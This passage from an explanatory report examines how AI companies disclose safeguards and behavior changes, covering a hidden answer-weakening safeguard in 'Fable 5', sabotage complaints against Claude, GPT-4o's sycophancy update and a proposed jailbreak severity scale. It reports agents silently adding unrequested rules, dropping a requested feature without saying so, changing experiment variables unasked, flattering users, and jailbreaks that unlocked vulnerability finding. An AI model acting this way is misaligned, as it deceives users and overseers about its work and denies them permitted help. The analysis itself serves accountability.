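- For a user in a targeted organization: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 90%

An average user who suspected sabotage after a poor answer would be wrong about 167 times out of 168, while someone in a targeted organization would usually be right. The two should therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same poor answer and the same published statistics.

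The 90% figure depends heavily on how much traffic the targeted organizations produce. Anthropic said they made up fewer than 0.1% of organizations, but their share of traffic could be larger because companies that build AI models could be very heavy users. If they produced 1% of traffic, the safeguard would affect 3% of their answers, and the chance that a poor answer was deliberate would fall to about 38%. The assumption that every weakened answer is poor matters less. If only half were noticeably poor, the original figures would be about 0.3% and 81%.

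Most researchers wouldn't know which group they were in. Under the original assumptions, someone who saw a one-in-ten chance that they worked for a targeted organization should put the chance that a poor answer was deliberate at about 38%. That is far too high for someone deciding whether to spend another day debugging. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was reassuring for most customers, but not for the AI researchers who were protesting.

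If a company reliably notifies users when a safeguard affects an answer, a researcher who gets a poor answer and no notice can treat it as an ordinary failure and look for the bug. Much of the benefit of notices therefore goes to people who never receive one, provided they believe the company always sends them.

### The sabotage complaints of November 2026

By late November, some users didn't believe it. After Pietro Schirano complained on November 24 that Claude models sabotage machine learning research, others offered what they saw as proof. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a test by a developer known as Astropulse, who compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects, and Gemini reported that Claude had chosen to slow down the developer's tools. A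 Hacker News discussion passed 600 points.

This is weak evidence of intent. Two training runs can differ for many reasons, such as one AI system making better choices. An AI auditor can also detect slow code without being able to tell why another model wrote it that way.

Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating service Keeper, was using Claude to build racial and IQ filters and complained that it had "silently added rules" to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. Pearl describes a timestamped post in which the agent seemingly agreed to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal.

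Edwin Wee Arbus, the Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to overcaution. He suggested asking Claude to review and remove the rules it had made for itself, and said Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

Overcaution would explain Kozloski's case well, if the description is accurate. It is a less convincing explanation for a slow training run, where it isn't obvious what rule Claude would have been following. Whether or not anyone intended it, an agent that drops a requested feature without telling the user fails Anthropic's own standard, because Claude's constitution asks it to be open about refusing.

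*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. Developers build current models to work for long periods without asking questions, so the models make many decisions users never see. When Breunig ran some unusual experiments, Claude treated passing remarks as instructions and silently changed several variables before the next run. GPT models, GLM models and models with their guardrails removed caused similar problems, so a safeguard is an unlikely cause in those cases. Instructions to keep variables fixed and test one change at a time largely solved the problem.

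Breunig considered the claims of deliberate sabotage unsubstantiated, since nobody seemed to have released full logs or repeatable experiments. Schirano said that Claude would admit to "a mistake", but such admissions don't substantiate the claims either, because models tend to apologize to an angry user even when their work was good.

There may also be other causes. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites the system card for the newest models, which reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who saw this could easily mistake it for sabotage, though the percentage alone doesn't explain why the model quit.

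Anthropic replied to the new accusations only through Arbus's posts on X. KIberblick noted on November 28 that the company had still not published an official notice, and by then Arbus's first exchange with Schirano had gone offline. The changelog in the June system card already recorded the end of the hidden safeguard, but anyone looking for the company's reply had to find Arbus's posts or press reports about them.

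### Skills limited in training

The complaints had some basis, because Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills. In its November 9 launch post, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic said it had limited the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. These include writing low-level code for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. The limits hold both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to about the level of Opus 5.5 in these skills.

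The company said it had made sure the changes didn't affect related skills such as agentic coding, hardware development and traditional machine learning research. It also said it doesn't alter those skills while users are working with the model. For a few topics, including low-level code for some unusual AI chips, requests visibly fall back to Opus 5.

This was a far better disclosure than the one in June. Anthropic put it in the launch post, where customers would look, and compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 in a way that anyone with access to both models can test. If Fable 5.2 were much worse at writing chip code, that would count against the company's account. Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a rival model. The announced limits could explain that result, so it isn't evidence of a secret safeguard.

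A limit set in training also doesn't depend on how a classifier labels the user. The June safeguard could have weakened one researcher's answer but not a colleague's. The new limit applies to everyone who uses the model, including organizations with access to Mythos, so nobody has to wonder whether they've been singled out.

Users still get no notice when the limit affects an answer, and it isn't entirely clear which work the limit covers. An academic who tries a small change to a language model might call it traditional machine learning research, while Anthropic might call it improving an architecture. The academic can compare Fable's answer with another model's, but can't find out from Fable how well it would have done without the limit.

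The system card seems to draw less attention to the change than the launch post does. In the post, Anthropic refers readers to Section 1.5 of the card for the fallbacks. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, concentrating on what was new, and found "no meaningful differences" between its first section and those of earlier cards. Someone who checked only the first section for changes could easily miss the training limits. In June, by contrast, readers who relied on the launch post were at a disadvantage.

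### Whether the distrust lasted

Breunig doubts the sabotage claims but takes them as proof that people working at the cutting edge of AI no longer trust Anthropic, largely because of the hidden safeguard. There is some evidence that the safeguard contributed. Users in November were sharing screenshots of the June system card, and Lambert had written on June 11 that the quick reversal didn't fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken. The reaction would also be reasonable, because once a company has hidden one safeguard, users who get a poor answer have more reason to suspect another.

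Posts by angry users can't show how common this distrust is, or how much of it began in June. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that quiet changes had made Claude Code worse, according to Goldman. About two weeks before the November complaints, Anthropic gave users a new reason for suspicion by announcing the limits in Fable 5.2. In 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had suspected OpenAI of using safety as a pretext, so this kind of distrust isn't unique to Anthropic.

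Figures on how many people stopped using Fable in June wouldn't settle the matter either. Anthropic corrected the system card on June 11 and suspended Fable 5 for everyone the next day because of the US export controls. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the export control order as the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict access to a model. Users had barely a day with the visible version of the safeguard before the model became unavailable until July 1. A researcher who switched to a competitor that month might have been angry about the hidden safeguard, or might have needed a model that was available.

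## Announcing a restriction and recording changes in model behavior

A notice comes too late for someone who has already paid for a model or built a product on it. People need an announcement so they can plan ahead. They also need a changelog, a dated public record of changes, so they can later find out why a model seems different.

### What to put in an announcement

Suppose a biology teacher is deciding whether to pay for a chatbot to help her write lessons, and the company is about to add a biology safeguard. A useful announcement would tell her:

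- What changes. "Stronger biology protections" tells her very little. "Questions about viruses will go to an older model" lets her try the older model before she pays.
- Who it affects. The safeguard might apply to the app but not to organizations that the company has vetted.
- When it starts, so that she can finish a unit on viruses first.
- Why the company is adding it. If the reason is bioweapons, she can guess that questions about photosynthesis will be safe.
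- What it will cost harmless users, with a rate for biology questions.
- How long it will last. She might wait out a stopgap.
- What she can use instead.

How much the restriction will affect harmless use and how long it will last are the hardest details to supply, because the company may not know either on the first day. It can still admit this and promise a date for an update, for example, "We don't know yet how many harmless questions this will catch, and we will publish a figure by August 1." The teacher would then at least know when to look again.

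### Two explanations of Fable 5's false positives

On June 30, 2026, the day before Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic announced the classifier it had trained to block the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic told users that blocked requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during "routine coding and debugging tasks". Companies don't often volunteer a safeguard's drawbacks in the post that introduces it. Because Anthropic named the tasks, programmers could tell that they would be affected.

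But "more often" covers a wide range of rates. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of requests, an agent working through a job of 200 requests has about a 33% chance of being interrupted by at least one false positive, assuming that the errors are independent. If it wrongly flags 2%, the chance is about 98%. A programmer running short jobs could ignore the lower rate. Anthropic reported that the classifier's block rate was over 99%, but didn't report its false positive rate. It promised to keep refining the classifier but gave no date by which false positives should fall.

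The reason was also hard to follow. Anthropic had found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which would now receive the blocked requests. Anthropic also described the work that the technique had unlocked as routine and defensive. Programmers would therefore face more false positives so that Fable would stop doing something Anthropic didn't consider dangerous.

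There may be a good reason for that. Closing a small gap in the safety margin could make it harder for attackers to reach anything worse. The US government had also imposed its export controls after learning of the technique, and Anthropic worked closely with it on the new classifier. The post doesn't describe the classifier as a condition for lifting the controls. If it was, saying so would have been the most useful explanation for users, because they would have known the decision wasn't Anthropic's alone.

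The biology announcement on August 7 was much better. Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" and had known this would frustrate people. It said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It also explained why harmless biology is hard to separate from the dangerous kind. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

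Anthropic stated just as clearly in the post that people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork would see far fewer fallbacks after the update, and that clinicians would get more help. It acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised vetted researchers access without giving a date.

Anthropic published this explanation two months after launch, although it could have written most of it on the first day, when it already knew that it was blocking nearly all biology and why. In the launch post, it had warned only that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, which would not have prepared a biology teacher for a block on nearly the whole subject. The system card was more informative, since Anthropic wrote there that it had "prioritized robustness and coverage" to launch sooner and would improve precision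 later. Secrecy can't have been the reason for the delay, because telling attackers that a classifier blocks almost everything doesn't help them find its boundary.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks was the only important fact that Anthropic could not have disclosed earlier, and it is hard to use without knowing how often fallbacks happened before. A nurse who had been getting 20 fallbacks a week might now expect 3 if her questions resemble the ones Anthropic tested, while a virologist should expect almost no change.

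### How much notice users need

Companies have given anything from no notice to five weeks.

| Change | Announced | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's launch safeguards | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | None |
| Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier | June 30, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 1 day |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | October 29, 2025 | November 25, 2025 | 27 days |
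| Anthropic's 2025 Usage Policy | Mid-August 2025 | September 15, 2025 | About a month |
| Anthropic's 2026 Usage Policy | October 8, 2026 | November 12, 2026 | 35 days |

The right length for a notice period depends on what people have to do before the change. Fable's launch safeguards needed no notice period, only a complete description, because nobody relies on a new model yet. Removing something that people already use does require notice.

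Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, was facing several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit until the ban began. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users, and the company's reasons included concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". By giving this reason, the company let families know not to expect the feature back once the filters improve.

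Because the company gave notice, minors had almost four more weeks to use a feature it had decided they shouldn't have. Ending it overnight could have been worse for some of them. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that teenagers might be at risk of self-harm when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state of California for a public service announcement. A gradually falling limit is a sensible compromise because it reduces exposure right away and gives parents time to prepare.

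Anthropic's notice period in October 2026 mattered most to teams that build products on Claude. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026) revised the rules on deceptive campaigns, elections, surveillance and high-risk uses such as health and finance, and added a rule against abusing its models. The press concentrated on the abuse rule, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, called the least important part for these teams. Anthropic said that most of the changes only clarified existing rules, but Cornelißen noted that customers or a company's own lawyers can now hold a team to the explicit wording. The teams could use the five weeks to check their products, while users who abuse the chatbot need no preparation to stop.

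The abuse rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company limited the rule to extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempted ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research. This describes well who the rule affects, but the consequences were harder to find out. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the news spread through a screenshot on X, where Anthropic's Edwin Wee Arbus clarified in a reply that the main response would still be for Claude to end the conversation.

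Sood also observed that the available wording didn't explicitly mention bans. But a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any rule. Someone worried about losing an account would have to read that clause together with a reply on social media. Goa adds that Anthropic has never published how often Claude ends conversations, an ability the company first gave two models in August 2025.

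Anthropic offers to email people when it changes its Usage Policy and several other legal documents, but the offer doesn't cover new classifiers. The June classifier probably changed more for the average programmer than the October policy did.

### When advance notice would defeat the purpose

Some safeguards would fail if the company announced them early. Suppose a rival is copying a model by collecting 100,000 answers a day, and the company gives 35 days' notice of a limit on bulk requests. The rival can collect another 3.5 million answers before the limit begins, or more if it speeds up. If the company announced a fix for a jailbreak before the fix was ready, attackers would learn that a working technique exists and roughly how much time they have to find it.

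Companies can decide whether to announce a restriction early by asking whether anyone could do lasting harm by acting before it takes effect. Stolen answers and weapons instructions remain useful after the restriction begins. But nobody can stockpile abusive conversations with Claude, so announcing that rule early did Anthropic no harm.

A company can announce a safeguard on the day it starts, even if the safeguard depends on surprise. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic defended its hidden safeguard by arguing that attackers can probe visible ones. That is a reason not to notify each user, but it didn't justify leaving the safeguard out of the launch post, because the system card already disclosed it.

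### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI thought too subtle to announce

Sometimes a company announces nothing because it expects users not to notice. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

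OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to launch.

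OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected it to be "fairly subtle", and the release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. The company promised to communicate future updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and to include known limitations. Near the end of the same post, however, it promised only to "try to communicate" subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. This weaker wording leaves OpenAI to decide which changes are meaningful, a judgment it got wrong with this update.

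Willison (2025) was pleased that ChatGPT users would finally get release notes. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that OpenAI's talk of a more "intuitive and effective" personality avoided the real problem, absurd and unearned praise. Another wanted a simple changelog before each update and the option to postpone or decline the update. A company could let users postpone or decline a change in tone, but not most safeguards, because the people they are meant to stop would be the first to decline them.

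The promise was hard to apply in September 2025, when OpenAI began rerouting emotional messages after an announcement whose only example was acute distress. OpenAI may not have thought the promise applied, since a router isn't strictly a model update. But to a subscriber, ChatGPT had again started answering differently without an adequate explanation.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

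In spring 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and some suspected Anthropic of making it worse on purpose. The complaints turned out to have real causes, as Willison (2026) noted. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 23, traces them to three changes, none of which was a safeguard:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
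- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, which hurt the quality of its code. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic explained the first change in a dialog inside the product and later added a notice at startup, but most users stayed on the medium setting, and complaints continued. Users who see an announcement may still not connect poor results with a setting that changed two weeks earlier. Anthropic's post doesn't mention any announcement of the other two changes.

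InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting wildly different problems, because the symptoms varied with the model, the date and how people worked. Anthropic initially struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own staff couldn't reproduce the problems. A public changelog would have let users compare their experience with recorded changes. The March 26 entry would have been wrong, since Anthropic believed it was clearing the reasoning only once. But a programmer whose sessions lost context after a lunch break could still have read the entry, suspected the idle timer and sent a far more useful report.

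Anthropic has since opened an account on X to explain product decisions, with the same updates on GitHub. It also promised broader tests and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, and wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers. Anthropic could say that the sentence was about saving money or computing power, and the sentence was true of the three changes in the post. Users who remembered the sentence in June would still have felt misled, so a company should make a promise like this only if it also intends to keep it for safeguards.

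### Why changes in behavior are hard to describe

Even a company that wants to write a good changelog will find some changes hard to put into words. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a change in its behavior is usually a change in how often something happens. After the complaints, Anthropic tested the April instruction about short messages more broadly, and one evaluation fell by 3%. Suppose that means a programmer's tasks now succeed 77% of the time instead of 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the programmer would need this many tasks from before the change and as many again from after it:

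7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. Few people will ever collect that many comparable tasks, so most who say they noticed such a drop are probably reacting to chance or something else. The company can run thousands of tests, but only for behavior it has thought to test.

Even large trials can miss rare behavior. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change that harmed one in 10,000 of them would harm 50,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only one such person on average. Changes can also interact, as they did in GPT‑4o, so a company may describe each change accurately and still not describe the new model accurately.

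Developers do know what they did, however. They can record that they added an instruction, changed a default or retrained a classifier, along with the date. The entry can also give the effect they expect and what they did and didn't test, and they can correct it when they learn more. An honest entry for the GPT-4o update might have read, "We added user ratings as a training signal. Some testers found the tone slightly off. We have not tested for excessive agreement." OpenAI knew all of that before launch, and writing the last two sentences might have made it reconsider the launch.

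### What existing records leave out

AI companies' existing records were built for different purposes, and each misses some safety changes. Anthropic's Usage Policy has the most complete history. The current version shows its effective date and links to the previous one. Old versions such as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) stay online, labeled as replaced, so anyone can check exactly how a rule changed. But the policy covers what users may do, so a classifier can become much stricter without any change to the policy.

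OpenAI's Model Spec also has dated versions and release notes, but they describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The spec already discouraged sycophancy when GPT-4o became sycophantic, so someone who followed only the spec's revisions would have seen no sign of the problem.

ChatGPT's model release notes are closer to what users need, because they describe the product. The October 3, 2025, entry covered the change in how ChatGPT handled sensitive messages, but OpenAI reported the measured improvement in a separate document.

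A system card's changelog mainly records corrections to the document. On June 11, 2026, Anthropic used the one for Fable 5 to record the end of its hidden safeguard. The entry follows a correction to a benchmark setting and a switch from British to American spelling. It refers to the "initial version" of the safeguards on frontier AI development, followed by "We have updated the behavior of these safeguards and the associated descriptions". It also mentions a fallback to an Opus model and lists the sections with new wording, but it does not disclose that the initial version was hidden or that it weakened answers.

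A more useful entry would appear under its own heading, apart from the spelling corrections, and might read:

> On June 11, 2026, we changed how Fable 5 handles requests about developing advanced language models. From its launch on June 9 until this change, we deliberately had Fable 5 give weaker answers to some of these requests without telling users. It now passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The Claude apps show a notice naming the model, while the API blocks the request and returns a category unless the developer has turned on fallback. The safeguard covers work such as preparing training data, building systems for training across many computers, and designing AI chips. We added it because we worry about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It will flag more harmless requests than the hidden version did. We do not know how many yet and will publish a figure by July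 11. We have not set an end date for the safeguard. Anyone who used Fable 5 for this kind of work before the change should check the answers or run the requests again.

The July date is invented, and Anthropic would have to choose one it could meet. Everything else in the entry was either public by June 11 or something the company could easily have stated. An attacker would learn little from the entry, because it contains no thresholds or sample prompts and the topics were already in the system card. The entry's final sentence would have helped the affected researchers most, since some of them may have kept the weakened code without learning that they should replace it.

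## What security advisories and software updates show

Software companies have decades of practice at telling users about protections that inconvenience them. They publish security advisories that describe a flaw, its severity and what users should do about it. They also release patches that can slow a computer down or break something, and researchers have studied how people respond to the next update after a bad one.

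### The parts of an advisory

An advisory starts with an identifier. The flaw nicknamed Java4Shell, which became public in November 2026, is identified as CVE-2026-114938. It could let attackers run code on servers that host widely used Java applications, although exploiting it is tricky and depends on the server's processor (Zorz, 2026, *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw*). An administrator who reads about it under three different headlines can tell from the number that they all concern the same flaw. Anthropic's hidden safeguard had no number that people sharing screenshots of the June system card in November could have looked up to see that the safeguard had ended on June 11.

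The company then lists the affected versions, scores the severity, explains what an attacker could do, and links to the fix. It may suggest a workaround for people who can't install the fix right away, such as turning off the vulnerable feature. It describes known side effects in the advisory or the patch notes. It also credits whoever found the flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle security flaws, has also published an advisory about jailbreaks. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked on several chatbots. Anthropic's post of June 30, 2026, about the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, had most of the same parts as an advisory, though it wasn't a formal one.

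| Part | CERT advisory, April 2025 | Anthropic's post, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | VU#667211 | None |
| Affected products | Eight AI services, without model versions | Fable 5 |
| Severity | Low on their own, no score | Borderline, no score |
| Consequence | Help with drugs, weapons, phishing and malware | Finding software vulnerabilities and, in one case, showing how to exploit one |
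| Fix | Various companies changed their services | A classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| Workaround | None | Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests |
| Side effects | None listed | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| Credit | Two named people | Amazon researchers |

Anthropic's post was more useful to users than the CERT advisory because it described side effects. Someone whose chatbot began refusing more harmless questions in spring 2025 couldn't have learned from the advisory whether the fixes were the cause.

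AI companies could copy the way the CERT advisory leaves room for disagreement. The CERT Coordination Center listed DeepSeek among the affected services, but it also printed DeepSeek's reply that the reported problem was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture, and recorded DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected". Readers can see that the two sides disagree and judge for themselves.

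Most software advisories include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates* (Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens, 2024) explains that the base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage it allows. Under version 2, a flaw that lets an attacker take full control of a system over the internet, without a password or any special conditions, scores 10. If the attack works only under rare conditions, the score drops to 7.6. The score doesn't measure any loss of speed or features that the fix causes.

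Scores also help people decide what to read. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ended its weekly roundups of new vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, reports that the agency wanted to help companies sort through a surge in bug reports driven by AI. An AI company that logged every small classifier adjustment would also give its users too much to sort through, so it should list the changes that affect the most people first.

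### A severity score for jailbreaks

In the same June post, Anthropic proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
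- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Within days, Anthropic turned these into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. They can raise the final level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

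The same jailbreak can become less severe over time because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software that scored 10 on CVSS. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

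The scale has made modest progress since then. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic used the four criteria to explain what a critical jailbreak would be, and reported no evidence of one for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. In late November, its page about the scale still called it an early draft. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the proposal as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that vulnerability specialists reached years ago.

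*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the CJS scale as a tool for companies and governments. It could also help users check a company's reasons. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. By that account, the jailbreak added almost no capability, so it would probably have been rated CJS-0. A programmer who saw "CJS-0" next to "more false positives in routine coding" could reasonably have asked why the new classifier was worth it.

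A score that changes over time would also give users a reason to ask when a safeguard will end. For example, if a company restricts a skill because no other model has it, the case for the restriction weakens once several other models have it.

But a severity score measures only the jailbreak, and users also need to know how often the safeguard will block harmless work. Developers would have a conflict of interest, since they would often be scoring jailbreaks of their own models. A high score helps a company justify an unpopular safeguard, while a low one might help it avoid government intervention like the June export controls.

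The list that Anthropic published alongside the draft scale is more useful to most users. It sorts cybersecurity work into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two, such as writing ransomware or testing whether one can break into a network. They also block a large fraction of the third, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems. They aren't supposed to block the fourth, which includes debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities and taking malware apart to study it. A programmer whose debugging request falls back can tell that it's a mistake worth reporting, and someone blocked while scanning public servers can tell that the block was probably deliberate.

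### Keeping the attack secret, but not the fix

Security researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw they find. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and the two publish the details together on an agreed date. The CERT Coordination Center notified most of the affected AI companies on March 6, 2025, and published its advisory 50 days later. Meta had 38 days' notice and X had 17.

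The delay before disclosure matters because attackers quickly exploit published flaws. Tamanna and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 94% of exploitation happened within 30 days of public disclosure, while companies took 23 to 40 days on average to release a patch. Publishing a flaw on the day it was discovered would leave many users exposed for weeks.

Coordinated disclosure keeps the method of attack secret until a set date, and when the patch arrives, users learn that it exists and what it is for. By contrast, Anthropic hid the effects of a safeguard in Fable 5 from the people it affected and set no date for telling them. It handled the Amazon technique much more like a software flaw, announcing the problem, the new classifier and the classifier's drawbacks together once the classifier was ready.

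Software companies sometimes fix flaws without announcing them, but attackers usually soon find out what was fixed by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They can't do this with a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because they have no copy of it. An AI company can keep a safeguard secret for longer, which makes secrecy more tempting.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, chip makers and software companies disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that together affected most processors then in use. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next. These predictions left traces that a malicious program could use to read passwords and other private data. The Meltdown patch put a stricter barrier between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. Crossing that barrier takes time, so programs that constantly read and write files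 slowed down the most.

Google researchers had told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies planned to go public on January 9, 2018. They ended up doing so on January 3, because the technology site The Register had worked out much of the story, partly from changes to Linux, whose code is public. The site gave a rough estimate of 5–30% for the slowdown. Over the next two weeks, the companies' own estimates became much more specific:

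- On January 3, Intel said that the slowdown would depend on the task, shouldn't be significant for the average user and would shrink over time.
- On January 9, Microsoft divided its forecast by the age of the computer. Most people with Windows 10 and a processor from 2016 or later wouldn't notice a difference. Some people with Windows 10 on older machines would, and so would most people with Windows 7 or 8 on older machines.
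- On January 10, Intel reported slowdowns of about 6% or less on its newest processors and 7–8% on the two previous generations, with up to 10% for some complex web applications.
- On January 17, Intel reported a slowdown of 0–2% in common server tests, but as much as 25% in one storage test.

Intel's first statement may have been accurate for the average user, but it was no use to anyone running a busy storage server. Microsoft's forecast was much better, even without exact percentages, because the owner of a 2014 laptop could tell what to expect. Biologists found with Fable 5 that AI companies' averages have the same weakness as Intel's statement.

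The patches also had unforeseen side effects. On January 22, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it was making some computers restart unexpectedly, and Microsoft soon released an update to turn that protection off. In 2019, Microsoft brought a faster defense developed at Google to Windows 10. An early estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and a company that publishes one should expect to correct it.

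Microsoft also let server administrators decide whether to turn the protections on. It advised them to consider whether their servers ran code they didn't trust when weighing security against speed.

### Apple's slowed iPhones

As batteries age, they can fail to deliver enough power during heavy use, and some older iPhones were shutting down without warning. In January 2017, Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which prevented many of these shutdowns by limiting the processor's speed on phones with weak batteries. The following month, Apple told customers that the update "improves power management during peak workloads to avoid unexpected shutdowns". This was true, but Apple didn't tell them that their phones might get slower.

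That December, a Reddit user reported that replacing the battery in an iPhone 6s had raised its score on Geekbench, a speed test, from 1466 to 2526. John Poole, the founder of the company that makes Geekbench, then compared results from many phones of the same model. Scores clustered around one value on iOS 10.2, but extra clusters appeared at lower scores on later versions, which suggested that software was slowing some phones. This was far better evidence than users had for the sabotage complaints against Claude in November 2026, because many people had run the same test on the same phone model before and after the change.

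Poole also pointed out that the secrecy could lead people with slow phones to think they needed a new phone when they only needed a new battery. At the time, Apple charged $79 to replace a battery and several hundred dollars for a new phone.

Apple confirmed the slowdown on December 20 and apologized on December 28. It acknowledged that some customers felt let down, denied that it had ever shortened a product's life to sell upgrades, and cut the price of a battery replacement to $29 for the next year. In March 2018, it added a screen showing the battery's condition and a setting to turn the slowdown off. From then on, it slowed a phone only after that phone had shut down unexpectedly.

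Many people chose the discounted battery replacement once they knew about it. According to the technology writer John Gruber, Apple's chief executive told staff that the company had replaced 11 million batteries under the discount, instead of the usual one or two million it would have expected. The lower price must explain part of the increase, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of disclosure alone.

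In 2020, Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a US class action, without admitting wrongdoing, and another $113 million to settle with more than 30 states. France fined it €25 million that year for failing to tell users that the updates could slow their phones. Italy had fined it €10 million in 2018. Apple kept the slowdown as an ordinary feature. The trade-off was defensible, and Apple could have explained it in one more sentence in early 2017.

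### How a bad update affects the next one

Apple's customers had a reason to be wary of the next update, and research suggests people learn this kind of lesson. In *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 Windows 7 users, all graduate students without a technical background, for about an hour each. The researchers described situations such as a browser asking to restart in the middle of a task, then asked the students what they would do and whether anything similar had happened to them.

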